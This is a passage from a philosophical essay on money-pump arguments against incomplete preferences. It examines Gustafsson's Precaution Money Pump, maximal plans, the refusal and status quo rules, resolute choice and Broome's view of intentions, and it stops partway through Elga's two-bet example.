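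Suppose that rationality requires her to follow the conservative rule. She goes on, planning to take B, but then takes A minus $100. The later choice breaks the rule, so that choice is irrational, and going on was not. Gustafsson accepts that the rule would in this way block his argument for caution, and with it the Precaution Money Pump. He also accepts that the rule escapes his objection to the counter-preferential form of resolute choice, since it never has the agent choose against her preference. But he disputes that leaving the plan would be irrational.

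### Why a maximal plan stays maximal

The academic's table contains no node at which she prefers to leave, and the same holds in every decision tree without chance events.

Let R(n) be the set of outcomes that she can still reach from node n. She never gains outcomes as she moves through the tree, so if node m comes after node n, R(m) is a subset of R(n). Suppose that at node 1 she adopts a plan that leads to outcome x, and that x is maximal there, which means that R(1) contains no y with y ≻ x. If she follows the plan as far as node m, R(m) still contains x. Every other outcome in R(m) was already in R(1), so she prefers none of them to x. Hence x is still maximal at m.

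The proof does not use completeness or even transitivity. It assumes that her preferences stay the same from node to node and that the outcomes include everything she cares about, but Gustafsson makes both assumptions in his own trees.

The agent also needs a maximal plan to start with, and she has one if the tree offers finitely many outcomes and her preferences contain no cycle. She can start from any outcome and keep moving to one she prefers to the last. Without a cycle she never returns to an outcome she has left, so, since there are finitely many, she must eventually reach one to which she prefers nothing.

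An agent with preference gaps but no cycles can therefore always avoid paying for what she could have kept for free, as long as she knows the tree and it involves no chance. A plan that ended in such a payment would not have been maximal, because the plan without the payment was available and she prefers its outcome. This also covers Hammond's tree, where caution did not help. One branch offers A minus $100 or B, and the other offers B minus $100 or A. If she plans to end with A, she takes the second branch, and once there she does not prefer B minus $100 to A.

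*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* distinguishes two desirable conditions. An agent is unexploitable if her preferences cannot force her into a sure loss. She meets the stricter condition of being opportunistic if she never accepts a sure loss and never passes up a sure gain. An agent who follows a maximal plan to the end meets both conditions in trees without chance events, because a plan that accepted a sure loss or passed up a sure gain would be dominated. The article also proposes a choice rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, under which the agent chooses among the plans that are both available and acceptable to her at the time.

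The converse of the theorem is false, because an outcome that is maximal at a late node need not have been maximal at the start. For example, A minus $100 is maximal once A is no longer available, but it was not maximal while A was. So an option's being maximal at a node may not be enough to make it a good choice there. Bradley reaches a related conclusion in *Pick the sugar*, using a puzzle about someone who faces a sequence of choices involving a scuba diving holiday and a safari, and finds the two impossible to compare. He argues that such a person can be rational over time, and that the link between what an agent prefers and what she may rationally do is subtler than decision theorists usually assume.

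### When chance plays a part

At a chance node, an event decides which way the agent goes. When there are chance nodes, a plan leads to a prospect, which assigns probabilities to outcomes, and the agent compares plans by comparing their prospects. The subset argument is no longer enough, because the prospect she faces at a later node was only part of what she compared at the start.

The independence axiom fills the gap in the proof. Suppose that she adopts a plan that takes her to node n with probability π, where π is more than 0 and less than 1. Let X be the prospect that the plan gives her from n onwards, and let Z be what it gives her if she never reaches n. Suppose that at n she could switch to a continuation with prospect Y, and that she prefers Y to X. Then a second plan was available at the start, identical to hers except that it continues with Y at n:

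her plan: π·X + (1 − π)·Z

the second plan: π·Y + (1 − π)·Z

By Independence, if Y ≻ X, she prefers the second mixture to the first. In that case she preferred the second plan at the start, and her own plan was not maximal. So if her plan was maximal at the start, she will not prefer any other continuation to her plan's at any node she has a positive chance of reaching.

Suppose a plan gives her an even chance of keeping the teaching post and an even chance of facing a choice between B and B minus $100. Under the plan, she would choose B minus $100 if she faced that choice. She can see at the outset that an otherwise identical plan in which she chooses B is better.

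The restriction to nodes with a positive chance matters only in odd cases. If she has no chance of reaching a node, changing what she would do there does not affect the plan's prospect, so a maximal plan can include a bad choice at that node.

Preference gaps are compatible with independence. Suppose the academic is torn between two ways of weighing salary against time for research. Each is an expected utility ranking, and she prefers one prospect to another only when both rank it higher. If both rank Y above X, both also rank any mixture containing Y above the same mixture with X in its place, so independence holds. Her preferences also contain no cycle, because neither ranking does. She has gaps wherever the two rankings disagree, but she can always find a plan that she will never prefer to leave. Gustafsson reports that Rabinowicz has modelled preference gaps along these lines, treating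 the agent as undecided among several complete orderings.

### Where the proof fails

The theorem does not apply to any plan open to the candidate with cyclic preferences. He prefers the full professorship (A) to the associate one (B), B to the assistant one (C), and C to A, so none of his plans is maximal.

He might hope to use Gustafsson's weaker standard instead, which excludes an option only if some rival is preferred both to it and to everything it is preferred to. On that standard he may plan for A at the start, because although he prefers C to A, he also prefers A to B and does not prefer C to B. But once he has declined B and reached node 3, only A and C are left, and C excludes A. An option that is admissible on this standard only because of a third option can become excluded when the third option is no longer available. This cannot happen to a maximal option.

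The man with the raffle ticket has a maximal plan, which is to keep his ticket. But his preferences violate independence, so the argument fails for him at the step that uses it. When he hears that the number is 34 or lower, his plan is no longer maximal, and the conservative rule then lets him sell.

This depends on a detail of his case. Gustafsson points out that people with the preferences found in the Allais paradox need not have any preference between the two prospects that are mixed with others to produce the paradox. In the raffle, these are the $2,400 and the 33/34 chance of $2,500. Suppose the man has a preference gap between them and is otherwise as before. When the organiser offers him the cash, he does not prefer it, so he can keep his ticket under the conservative rule and get the prospect he liked best at the start. His preferences would still violate expected utility theory,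 but he could carry out his plan without acting against them.

### The refusal rule

The essay *There are no coherence theorems* proposes a different policy for agents with incomplete preferences. Under this refusal rule, an agent never chooses an option that it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down.

The rule protects the academic at both nodes that worried her. At node 4 she has already turned down B, which she prefers to B minus $100, so she must keep A. At node 2 she has already turned down A minus $100, so she cannot take A minus $200. Working backwards from these predictions, she finds at node 1 that declining will leave her with A or B. She prefers A to A minus $100, and she does not prefer A minus $100 to B. Declining might bring something better and cannot bring anything worse, so the caution that previously made her pay now makes her decline.

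The refusal rule gives her more choice than keeping to a plan does. If she has planned to end with A, the conservative rule requires her to decline B at node 3, whereas the refusal rule allows her to take B or decline it. The conservative rule requires her to remember her plan, and the refusal rule requires her to remember every option she has turned down.

But the refusal rule depends only on what she has already turned down, so on its own it can leave her with no permitted option. For example, a tree might have two nodes. At node 1 she can take A or go on. At node 2 she can take A minus $100 or A minus $200. The rule permits her to go on at node 1, because she has not yet turned anything down. At node 2 she has turned down A, and she prefers A to both remaining options, so the rule forbids both. She can avoid this only by looking ahead at node 1 and seeing that both options at node 2 are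 worse than A.

The remedy is to apply the rule to whole sequences of choices, so that an agent does not follow one sequence if another available sequence leads to something they strictly prefer. If the agent knows the tree, this amounts to choosing a maximal plan. For an agent already partway through, the requirement becomes the refusal rule.

It also helps to read "choose" as "end up with". Suppose the academic has turned down B, and then learns that if she takes B minus $100 for a week, she can exchange it for A plus $500. If the rule applied to each step, she could not take B minus $100, and so would have to refuse a sure gain of $500. If it applies only to the post she ends up with, she can accept, because she has never turned down anything better than A plus $500.

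### Offers the agent did not foresee

So far the agent has known the whole decision tree, as a money-pump argument requires. When she receives most real offers, she does not know what choices will follow, and she would like to avoid losing money in those cases too.

If she is merely unsure whether an offer will come, she can treat it as a chance event. Suppose the academic thinks that if she swaps A for B, there is an even chance that someone will later let her swap B for A plus $100. She can plan to swap now and accept the later offer if it comes. If this plan is maximal at the start and her preferences satisfy independence, she won't prefer to leave it, whether or not the offer comes.

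An offer she never considered is harder to deal with. Suppose she moved to the research post, B, last year, and her old department now asks her back at $100 less than it used to pay. She made no plan that covers this, so the conservative rule doesn't apply. If she goes back, she ends up with A minus $100, having once had A.

Piper reports in *McClennen on Resolute Choice* McClennen's view that an agent who never resolved to do anything at a given node may still treat as relevant what she would have resolved earlier, had she considered the matter. The academic can ask what plan she would have made if she had known about the later offer. She would have planned to end with A or with B, and never with A minus $100. There may be no fact about which of the two she would have picked, since she has a gap between them. But she has already given up A, so only the plan to end with B fits what she has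 done, and she turns the old department down.

It is less clear why a resolve she never made should matter to her. McClennen's pragmatic case for resoluteness relied on coordination between earlier and later selves, which a merely hypothetical plan does not provide. Piper thinks the appeal to hypothetical resolves follows once one separates resoluteness from that pragmatic basis. An agent like the academic does not prefer the old department's offer to what she has, so she can follow the hypothetical plan without acting against her preferences. She uses it only to decide between two options that her preferences leave open.

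The refusal rule gives the same result without requiring her to work out what she would have planned. She turned down A when she took the research post, so she will not take A minus $100.

Neither approach gives guidance in every case. Suppose the research institute closes without warning, and her only choices are the old post minus $100 and the old post minus $200. She has turned down A, so the refusal rule forbids both. If she had known about the closure, she would have planned to stay where she was, but she can no longer do that. She should take the smaller loss, so the refusal rule needs an exception for cases where every remaining option would breach it. Her preference gap is not to blame for the $100 loss, because someone who preferred the research post would have made the same move and lost the same amount.

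### Holding on to the status quo

An agent can guard against some surprises without a plan or a record of past refusals. Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, observes that agents who cannot compare some of their options put their other goals at risk if they choose arbitrarily. If they want more money, for instance, arbitrary swaps can cost them money. He argues that the most obvious way to remove this danger is to stick to the status quo. On this view, people with incomplete preferences can be right to show what behavioural economists call status quo bias, the tendency to stay with what one has, because it protects their interests.

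This works perfectly in the Precaution Money Pump. The academic holds A and gives it up only for something she prefers to A. She prefers none of the exploiter's four offers, so she keeps A. She does not need to know how many offers there will be, and she only has to keep track of what she holds now.

However, the policy gives no guidance when nothing on offer counts as the status quo. If she has already resigned from the teaching post and must choose between B and A minus $100, she has no current holding to keep. The policy can also make her miss a sure gain. Suppose she knows that she can swap A for B today and B for A plus $100 tomorrow. If she considers today's swap by itself, she keeps A because she does not prefer B to it, and she misses the $100. If she compares whole plans, she sees that she can get A plus $100, which she prefers to A. She then swaps today and completes the plan tomorrow,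 since she does not prefer B to A plus $100. Status quo maintenance does as well as planning here only if she applies it to whole plans, which again requires foresight.

A person who follows the policy can also look irrational to an observer. When the academic holds B, she will not swap it for A. When she holds A minus $100, she will not swap it for B, but she will swap it for A. If the observer takes each decision to reveal a preference, she appears to prefer B to A, A minus $100 to B, and A to A minus $100, which is a cycle like the candidate's. But her preferences contain no cycle. The first two decisions were refusals to trade across a gap, and her only trade was an improvement. The dean could not lead her round this cycle, because she would refuse the trades that cross the gap.

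Choices can therefore be intransitive even when the preferences behind them are transitive, as Mandler discusses in *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice* (2005). Handfield applies a similar idea to ethics in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued that one thing can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. Handfield instead proposes that some of the options are incommensurate in value, and that rational agents reasonably stick to the status quo when they face them. In psychology, *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) develops a rational analysis of choice under incomplete preferences and applies it to status quo maintenance and to the sunk cost effect, which Gustafsson treats as a plain mistake.

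## Whether the plan must bind or need only be kept

Someone who defends the academic by pointing to her plan could be making any of three different claims. The first is that she can keep to the plan without being irrational. The second is that rationality requires her to keep to it, so leaving would be a mistake. The third is that she can be sure, when she sets out, that she will keep to it. The second and third can each be true without the other. She can be sure that she will walk to work tomorrow even though taking the bus would be no mistake, and she can know that she ought to finish a paper this week without being sure that she will.

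The weakest claim, which nobody disputes, is that keeping to the plan at the last node of a money pump is not irrational. If the academic has planned to end with the teaching post (A) and the exploiter offers her the research post (B) minus $100, she has a preference gap between the two, so she is not irrational to keep A. Gustafsson holds that a choice across a gap is neither rationally permitted nor irrational, though he adds that his argument does not depend on this distinction.

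She can also keep her money in the Precaution Money Pump just by keeping to the plan. But the pump is a test of whether her preferences are rational, and on Gustafsson's account she keeps her money only by choosing irrationally along the way. He makes the same objection to Arif Ahmed, who defends agents with cyclic preferences. Ahmed argues that such agents can avoid exploitation by regulating their own choices, even if backward reasoning shows them to be irrational. Gustafsson replies that this is irrelevant to whether their preferences are rational.

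So the academic seems to go wrong either way. If she pays, she has paid for something she could have kept for free, and if she declines, she has failed to take a rationally required precaution. To defend her, the defender has to show that the precaution isn't rationally required.

### The argument for caution

Gustafsson derives the precaution from the single-souring tree, in which the academic can keep A or go on to a choice between B and A minus $100. His principle applies to any tree of this shape. If she can have X now or go on to a choice between Y and a souring of X, and she does not prefer Y to the souring, she should take X. If she did prefer Y, she could count on herself to choose it, so going on would be safe.

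The derivation has four premises:

- Irrationality of Single Sourings: for someone who knows the tree, going on and then taking A minus $100 is an irrational sequence of choices.
- Rational Decomposition: if an agent makes an irrational sequence of choices, and her beliefs and preferences are not irrational, then at least one of those choices is irrational.
- Separability: at node 2 only B and A minus $100 are still open, and she does not prefer B, so taking A minus $100 is not irrational.
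- Future-Choice Independence: whether a choice is rational, and whether the beliefs and preferences behind it are, does not depend on what the agent in fact chooses later.

If she goes on and then takes A minus $100, some choice of hers was irrational. It wasn't the one at node 2, so it was the one at node 1. The last premise extends this conclusion to an academic who goes on and takes B. Suppose she does so and nothing about her is irrational. Had she taken A minus $100 instead, her earlier beliefs and preferences would have been the same, since choosing differently at node 2 would not have changed the past. Going on would then have been irrational. But whether going on was irrational can't depend on what she did next, so it was irrational even though she took B.

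Gustafsson supports blaming the first choice by asking what the agent would regret. At node 1 she turned down A, which she prefers to what she got, whereas at node 2 she turned down only B, which she doesn't prefer to it. This is a fair point about outcomes, but it is weaker if she went on in order to get B. She might then think that she should have taken either A at node 1 or B at node 2, which doesn't single out either choice as the mistake.

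Gustafsson also considers an argument that the second choice is the irrational one. It uses forward induction, a method from game theory that assumes past choices were rational. The academic could assume that she was rational to go on and infer that she must now take B, because going on would have been a mistake if she then took A minus $100. Gustafsson replies that the assumption is useful in games because it helps a player predict what others will do. At node 2, the academic is making her last choice, so there is nothing left to predict.

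His argument for Rational Decomposition is that if she violated no requirement at any moment of an afternoon, it is hard to see how she violated one during the afternoon. A familiar kind of counterexample does not undermine this argument. Suppose that either of two medicines would do a patient good but the two together are dangerous, and that the patient will take neither. Each medicine then looks worth taking, yet taking both would be a mistake. But this is a counterexample only if the patient decides about both at once. If the patient takes them one after the other, the second dose is the mistake, because by then it leads to a worse outcome than stopping would.

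Gustafsson has not always accepted Future-Choice Independence. In the earlier article *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, he held that going on would be permitted if the agent then chose B, and irrational if she then chose A minus $100. He now finds it implausible that a later choice could settle whether an earlier one was rational. He still allows that her expectations about later choices can matter, as they must if she reasons backwards. The older view has the awkward consequence that an agent who reasoned perfectly at node 1 might be unable to tell whether she was being rational.

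### What a requirement changes

Gustafsson also states the academic's rough rule of caution exactly, which makes clearer what a plan would have to do. An option's allowed outcomes are those the agent could reach by taking it and then making no irrational choices. Taking an option is irrational if at least one of its allowed outcomes is worse than some allowed outcome of the alternative, and none of the alternative's allowed outcomes is worse than any of the option's.

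Suppose the academic has planned to go on and take B. The table shows how the rule applies at node 1 under each of the three claims about her plan.

| Claim about the plan | Allowed outcomes of going on | Going on |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to it is not irrational | B; A minus $100 | irrational |
| She is also sure that she will keep to it | B; A minus $100 | irrational |
| Rationality requires her to keep to it | B | not irrational |

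The weakest claim, that she may keep to the plan, is compatible with all four premises. The argument requires only that taking A minus $100 at node 2 is not irrational, and that can be true even if taking B is not irrational either.

If rationality requires her to keep the plan, separability is false and the other three premises can all be true. Going on at node 1 was then permissible, and her mistake was to break her plan at node 2, which left her with A minus $100. This is why Gustafsson says that the conservative rule conflicts with separability only if it is a requirement. The refusal rule has the same effect here if it is a requirement, because she turned down A at node 1 and so may not take A minus $100. If it is only a policy that she happens to follow, it doesn't change which outcomes are allowed.

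So if the other three premises are sound, a defender needs the strongest claim and must explain why it would be irrational for the agent to leave the plan when she does not prefer to stay with it. A defender who relies on a weaker claim has to reject one of those premises.

### Being sure without being bound

The table's result for an academic who is certain that she would take B at node 2 is hard to accept. For her, going on amounts to swapping one post for the other, and nobody thinks that is irrational. She might be certain because she always settles such choices by taking the option with less paperwork, and B has less.

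Gustafsson grants that this looks puzzling, but he replies that none of the premises in the argument for caution are about her beliefs, so they should be just as plausible when she is certain as when she isn't. He suspects that people who find the result odd are thinking of a related claim, that it would be irrational for her to break her habit at node 2. That claim would block the argument, but accepting it means rejecting separability.

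He is right that her beliefs play no part in the derivation, but they may still affect how plausible the premises are. The Irrationality of Single Sourings seems weaker when she has good reason to be sure which path she will take. The complaint against the sequence is that she knowingly pays for what she could have kept for free. While she could still keep A, she had every reason to think that going on would cost her nothing, and by the time she gave up the $100, she could no longer keep A. She knew the tree throughout, which is all the premise requires, but that is different from knowing which path she would take.

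Suppose that a clerk makes the choice at node 2 for her, and that the clerk has always picked B for people in her position. Going on is then not irrational, and if the clerk gives her A minus $100 by mistake, she has been unlucky. When she makes the choice herself, she could have taken B, but blaming her for not taking it finds fault with her choice at node 2, and separability implies that this choice was not at fault. If so, her lapse looks much more like the clerk's, and the sequence is no longer obviously irrational. Gustafsson could insist that it was irrational because she made both choices, but he would then need a different reason from the one about knowingly paying.

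She does not have to be certain, either. Suppose, as before, that she is torn between two rankings and prefers one prospect to another only when both rankings agree. One puts the research post $1,000 ahead of the teaching post, the other puts it $1,000 behind, and both count money at face value. Let p be the probability that she would take B at node 2. On the ranking that favours B, the value of going on, compared with keeping A, is

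1,000p − 100(1 − p),

which is positive whenever p is greater than 1/11. The other ranking favours keeping A whatever p is. So as long as she thinks there is more than a one in eleven chance that she would take B, she has a gap between keeping A and going on, and she does not prefer to play safe.

In the Precaution Money Pump she needs more confidence, but still not certainty. Say that she has planned to end with A, and let q be the probability that she will decline all four offers. If she keeps to the plan, she is $100 better off than if she had paid at node 1. On the ranking that favours A, the worst that can happen is that she ends up with B minus $100, which is $1,000 worse than paying. Declining is therefore better on this ranking whenever

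100q > 1,000(1 − q),

that is, whenever q is greater than 10/11. The ranking that favours B then agrees, since the only outcome it counts as worse than paying is a loss of $200 at node 2, and she is much more likely to keep to her plan than to accept that. So if she is at least 91 percent sure of herself, she simply prefers to decline. Gustafsson's caution still tells her to pay the $100 when she is 99 percent sure.

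This calculation treats her later choices as events she can forecast, but so does backward reasoning. If she may predict her choices from knowing that she is rational, it is not clear why she may not predict them from knowing her habits.

The defender still has to explain where her confidence comes from. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013), a paper on McClennen's proposal, identifies psychological feasibility as the fundamental problem with resolute choice. This is a serious difficulty for the man with the raffle ticket, who has to turn down cash he prefers. The academic has no contrary preference to overcome, so nothing in particular makes her likely to waver, but her preferences don't make her likely to keep to the plan either.

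The academic is at a disadvantage here compared with an expected utility agent. If an expected utility agent would take B over A minus $100, she prefers B, and she can predict her choice by trusting her own rationality. The academic must also trust herself to keep to her plan. One might conclude that her preferences are at fault after all, since they make her depend on a steadiness that other people can do without.

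In the money-pump argument, Gustafsson moves from exploitation to irrational preferences through a principle he calls Preferential Invulnerability. It says that if there is a possible situation in which having certain preferences forces an agent to violate a requirement of rationality, then those preferences are irrational in every situation. If confidence can make going on rational, the academic's preferences don't force her to violate any such requirement when she has good reason to trust herself. They might lead her to pay if she doubted herself, but the argument needs more than that, because self-doubt can also lead people with orthodox preferences to pay. A man with such preferences may pay $100 for a taxi because he expects that, if he walked home past the casino, he would go in and lose $200. He could have made the journey for free, but the fault doesn't lie in his preferences. The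 comparison is imperfect, because his lapse would be irrational and hers would not.

The same difference matters to an objection that Gustafsson discusses about cyclic preferences. The candidate in the dean's office could complain that he was never really able to keep his full professorship for free, because he could not make his later self turn down the other contracts. Gustafsson replies that the candidate's cyclic preferences prevented him from securing that result, so they are still the source of the problem. The academic's gap, by contrast, never gives her a reason to accept the exploiter's last offer, and it equally allows her to decline. If she can't count on declining, her gap is only part of the explanation.

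### Faulting the sequence and none of its steps

Another defender might accept that the pair of choices is irrational but deny that either choice is irrational on its own. This means giving up Rational Decomposition. The academic could then go on at node 1 without being irrational, and the argument for caution would fail.

Gustafsson reports a case that Rabinowicz proposed in 2012 as a counterexample of this sort. An agent is undecided between two rankings. One puts B first, then A, then A minus $100. The other puts A first, then A minus $100, then B. The first ranking supports swapping A for B, and the second supports swapping B for A minus $100. But both put A above A minus $100, so neither supports making both swaps. An appealing account of what goes wrong when she makes both is that she acts on one view of her career and then on the other, and so loses $100.

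Gustafsson objects that the example, as it stands, depends on an agent who looks only one step ahead. Rabinowicz suggested to him that the agent could instead be wrongly confident that she will take B, like the confident academic when she turns out to be mistaken. Gustafsson then returns to his main argument, that people make their choices one at a time. A requirement that applies only to the whole sequence, and never to anything the agent does at a particular moment, gives her no way to avoid the irrational sequence.

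An agent could use a requirement on whole sequences of choices at node 1 to decide what to plan, since it rules out going on with the intention of taking A minus $100. But at node 2 she can see that taking A minus $100 would complete an irrational sequence and that taking B would not. If this makes it irrational to take A minus $100, then one of the steps is irrational, and it is the step that separability was supposed to make permissible. If it makes no difference, she may knowingly complete an irrational sequence by a choice that is not itself irrational. Both options are awkward for the defender, and the first amounts to accepting a requirement of much the same kind as the conservative rule. A defender who takes the first option gains nothing by also giving up Rational Decomposition.

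### Rationality as a local matter

One can also deny that the sequence is irrational. Rabinowicz's view of cyclic preferences in *Money Pump with Foresight* points in this direction. He had earlier argued that agents who look ahead can't be pumped, but in 1997 he found a pump that works on them if the exploiter is persistent. He still declined to conclude that cyclic preferences are irrational. He thinks that, if they are, this has to be shown by other means.

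Part of Rabinowicz's case is a comparison with a principle called Reflection, which ties an agent's present degrees of belief to those she expects to have later. A persistent bookmaker can exploit someone who violates it by offering her a series of bets over time. Rabinowicz uses this to question whether being exploitable always proves that an agent is irrational. He agrees with McClennen that a resolute agent can't be exploited, but he denies that rationality requires anyone to be resolute, because he thinks rationality in action is a local requirement and not a global one.

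On this view, the academic's plan is useful because it saves her money, but she would not be irrational to abandon it. Rabinowicz and Gustafsson therefore both reject the claim that rationality binds her to the plan, and her defence might seem to have lost its best support.

But if rationality is local, the argument for caution is weaker too. The Irrationality of Single Sourings is a global judgement, on which two choices are irrational together because of where they lead, while Separability is local. Gustafsson needs both, and he uses Rational Decomposition to infer from the irrationality of the pair that the choice at node 1 is irrational. Someone who thinks that rationality assesses actions only locally has no reason to call the pair irrational, so caution loses its main support. In the Precaution Money Pump, the academic may then take B at node 3 or decline it, and at node 1 she may pay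 or not. The exploiter might still get her money, but he can't rely on it, so his pump is no better than the single-souring one.

On this defence, an academic who goes on and takes A minus $100 has done worse than she could have, but has not been irrational. Many people will be more confident that it is irrational to knowingly pay for what one could have kept for free than they are of any general thesis about where rationality applies. If so, they should reject the local view in this form. They can still distinguish an academic who sees the loss coming when she could avoid it from one who had good reason to think she was avoiding it. The intuition that she is irrational is strong in the first case but much weaker in the second, and the derivation of the precaution needs it in both.

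## Whether past choices may count at a later choice

Suppose the academic declines the first three offers in the Precaution Money Pump, as she planned. At node 4 the exploiter offers to swap her teaching post (A) for the research post (B) minus $100. Her plan blocks the argument for caution only if it would be irrational to abandon the plan at this node, and Gustafsson finds it hard to see why it would be.

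Gustafsson asks what reason she had to plan as she did. She never preferred A to B minus $100. She ruled out a plan to end with B minus $100 because she had a better plan, to end with B at full salary. At node 4 she can no longer carry out the better plan, so that reason no longer applies. If she takes the last offer, her refusal at node 3 will seem foolish, since she could have had the same post with $100 more in salary. Gustafsson replies that this is a criticism of her choice at node 3 and doesn't affect whether she is rational at node 4.

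She has no other reason to favour A. She settled on A over B at the start without preferring it. A defender therefore has to show either that the chance she passed up at node 3 still matters, or that adopting the plan commits her to following it.

### Whether the lost opportunity is a sunk cost

If an academic refuses B minus $100 because she could have had B, the chance she passed up looks like a sunk cost. She can't get B at full salary whatever she does now, so letting the lost chance decide the matter seems like finishing a dull meal because one has paid for it. Gustafsson makes the same charge against agents who refuse a trade because they mind being money pumped.

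The comparison is only partly right. The diner has spent his money whether he finishes or leaves, and by finishing he does something he would rather not do. The academic still has her $100 at node 4 and loses it only if she accepts the offer, and she can keep A without doing anything she would rather not do. She can't recover the chance to have B, but her choice at node 4 still determines whether losing it leaves her worse off. If she keeps A, she has given up B for something she doesn't like less. If she accepts the offer, she has given up B for the same post minus $100.

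Gustafsson answers that it is irrational to pay for something one could keep for free, but that it need not be irrational to pay for something one can no longer have for free. At node 4 the research post costs $100, and she has no cheaper way to get it. The option she is considering already includes the $100 loss, and she still does not prefer A to it.

An everyday case shows how intuitions can conflict. A man sees a coat in a sale and knows that its price will go up by $20 the next day. He leaves it because he can't decide between the coat and the money. The next day he still can't decide, and he buys it at the higher price. If he had first seen the coat that day, nobody would object. Since he hadn't, many people will think he has been silly. A change of preference overnight would explain the purchase, but his preferences haven't changed. Gustafsson can agree that the man has been silly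 and say that his mistake was to leave the coat the day before. But leaving it was a good choice for someone who meant to keep his money.

The sunk-cost charge therefore has limited force. People go wrong with sunk costs when they let a past loss outweigh what they now prefer. An academic who uses the past only to decide between two options that her preferences leave open doesn't do this, so she is not irrational to keep A. But the defender also has to show that she would be irrational to take B minus $100, and the coat case supports that only for people who think the mistake was made on the second day rather than the first.

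### Intentions as reasons

Perhaps the plan itself gives her a reason to follow it. Many philosophers have thought that intending to do something is a reason to do it. Broome (2001) argues in *Are Intentions Reasons?* that it is not. Suppose you have no reason for or against doing something, and you decide to do it. If intentions were reasons, you would now have a reason to do it and none against, so you ought to do it. Broome finds it implausible that just deciding to do something could make it what you ought to do. He calls this the bootstrapping objection, following Michael Bratman, who raised it in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*.

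The academic is in this position. She has no reason to favour either post overall, and she might have chosen between them by tossing a coin. If her plan were a reason, the toss would have determined which post she ought to have at node 4.

Broome still thinks that intentions make a difference. On his view they are subject to strict requirements of consistency, but these requirements don't give a person a reason to do what they intend. A man who intends to poison his neighbour, and believes that he must buy arsenic to do it, is inconsistent if he doesn't intend to buy any. Yet he has no reason to buy arsenic, because the poisoning isn't worth doing. He can also become consistent by giving up the intention to poison.

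Broome treats keeping to a decision in the same way. A person who intends to do something must do it unless she repudiates the intention. She may repudiate it without any reason, but drifting away from it without repudiating it is a lapse.

Broome applies this to incommensurable values, using God's command to Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose that neither obeying God nor saving Isaac is better, and that they aren't equally good. Abraham decides to obey and sets out, but at the foot of the mountain he changes his mind and takes Isaac home. Refusing at once would have been better, because it would also have saved Isaac, without the long journey and without giving the boy cause to fear his father. The case has the same structure as the single-souring tree. Abraham could have had A (refusing at once), but he went on to a choice between B (the sacrifice) and a worse version of A (turning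 back).

If intentions were reasons, Abraham's decision to obey would count in favour of killing his son, which is hard to believe. On Broome's account, he must go through with it as long as he still intends to, but he is free to give up the intention. So he may turn back, even though this leaves him worse off than if he had never set out.

This doesn't give the academic the protection she needs. She would be at fault if she took B minus $100 at node 4 while still intending to keep A. But she could repudiate her plan first and then accept, and on Broome's view neither step would be irrational. She could therefore still reach B minus $100 without an irrational choice, so under Gustafsson's rule of caution she should still take B at node 3, and so pay at node 1. Broome's requirement does help her in practice, because it gives her grounds to expect that she will end with A unless she reconsiders.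 With the figures used earlier, being 91 percent sure of ending with A was enough to make declining the better choice.

The philosopher Ruth Chang accepts, within limits, what Broome finds implausible. She thinks two options can be on a par, meaning that they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. When options are on a par, a person can give herself a reason to choose one by committing herself to it. If the academic has committed herself to teaching in this sense, she has a reason to keep A at node 4 that she lacked at the start.

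This would explain why leaving the plan is a mistake, but only for some plans. The academic might have picked A because she had to start somewhere, without committing to it, and the exploiter's tree then works against her as well as before. If she can withdraw a commitment as freely as she made it, she can remove the reason just before she accepts the last offer, and she is no better placed than Broome's agent. If she can't, it is unclear what stops her. Such a commitment may also give her a new preference for A, in which case her preferences here are no longer incomplete and plan-keeping is no longer what protects her.

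### Stable plans

Bratman, whose objection Broome borrows, nevertheless thinks that plans should be stable. According to Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, Bratman argues that people have good reason to form plans when they lack information, have limited capacity to process it, or are indifferent between their options. People who reopened every question whenever they could would get little done, so they do better to form plans and generally not reconsider them.

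In a money pump, however, the first two grounds are missing by design. The academic knows the whole tree, and the choice at node 4 takes only a moment. Indifference, or in her case a gap, is a ground for forming a plan, since she has to settle the matter somehow. It is less clearly a ground for keeping the plan once the exploiter has made his last offer.

She could say that she has a habit of not reversing decisions of this kind, and that the habit saves her money. It does, because a person who often crosses gaps and crosses back will keep losing $100. But the habit's general usefulness doesn't show that a single breach is irrational. Bratman himself has pressed a similar point against resolute choice. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, finds his objection convincing and describes it as an adaptation of J. J. C. Smart's objection to rule utilitarianism, the theory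 that one should follow the rules that do most good overall. Smart complained that someone who keeps such a rule when breaking it would do more good is worshipping the rule. Similarly, a resolute agent who keeps a plan when she would do better to leave it seems to be worshipping the plan. DeHelian and McClennen have replied in defence of resolute choice.

The objection is much weaker against the academic than against the candidate in the dean's office or the man with the raffle ticket, because only those two would do better by their current preferences if they left their plans. The academic's habit benefits her over time and never requires her to choose something she disprefers, so she has good reason to adopt it. It remains open whether she makes a mistake if she departs from it once without giving up anything she prefers.

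Bratman also connects the stability of plans with self-governance over time. On his view, someone who directs her own life makes decisions that are defensible at the time, and her later conduct also fits with what she decided before. An academic who chooses teaching, drops it for no reason at the next offer, and loses $100 in the process doesn't seem to be directing her own life in this sense.

This describes what goes wrong better than the sunk-cost comparison does, but it appeals to something the academic may not value. If she wants to direct her life in this way, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes, and she may simply prefer keeping A as planned. If she cares only about posts and money, the defender has to say that rationality requires her to govern herself over time whether she cares about it or not. That claim can be defended, but it is at least as controversial as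 separability.

### Elga's two bets

Elga's own argument is about belief, but it raises the same problem, and he considers plan-keeping as a reply. He argues against the view that a rational person can have imprecise degrees of belief. He imagines a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It's natural to say that no exact figure is right for your confidence that the next object will be toothpaste, and that your confidence covers a range, perhaps from 10 to 80 percent.

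Let H be a proposition you are unsure about in this way. You care only about money, and each extra dollar is worth as much to you as the last. Someone offers you bet 1 and, once you have answered, bet 2. You know beforehand that both offers are coming and that your opinion about H won't change between them.

| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 only | lose $10 | win $15 |
| Bet 2 only | win $15 | lose $10 |
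| Both bets | win $5 | win $5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

If your degree of belief in H is an exact number p, the expected values of the bets are

bet 1: 15(1 − p) − 10p = 15 − 25p

bet 2: 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10.

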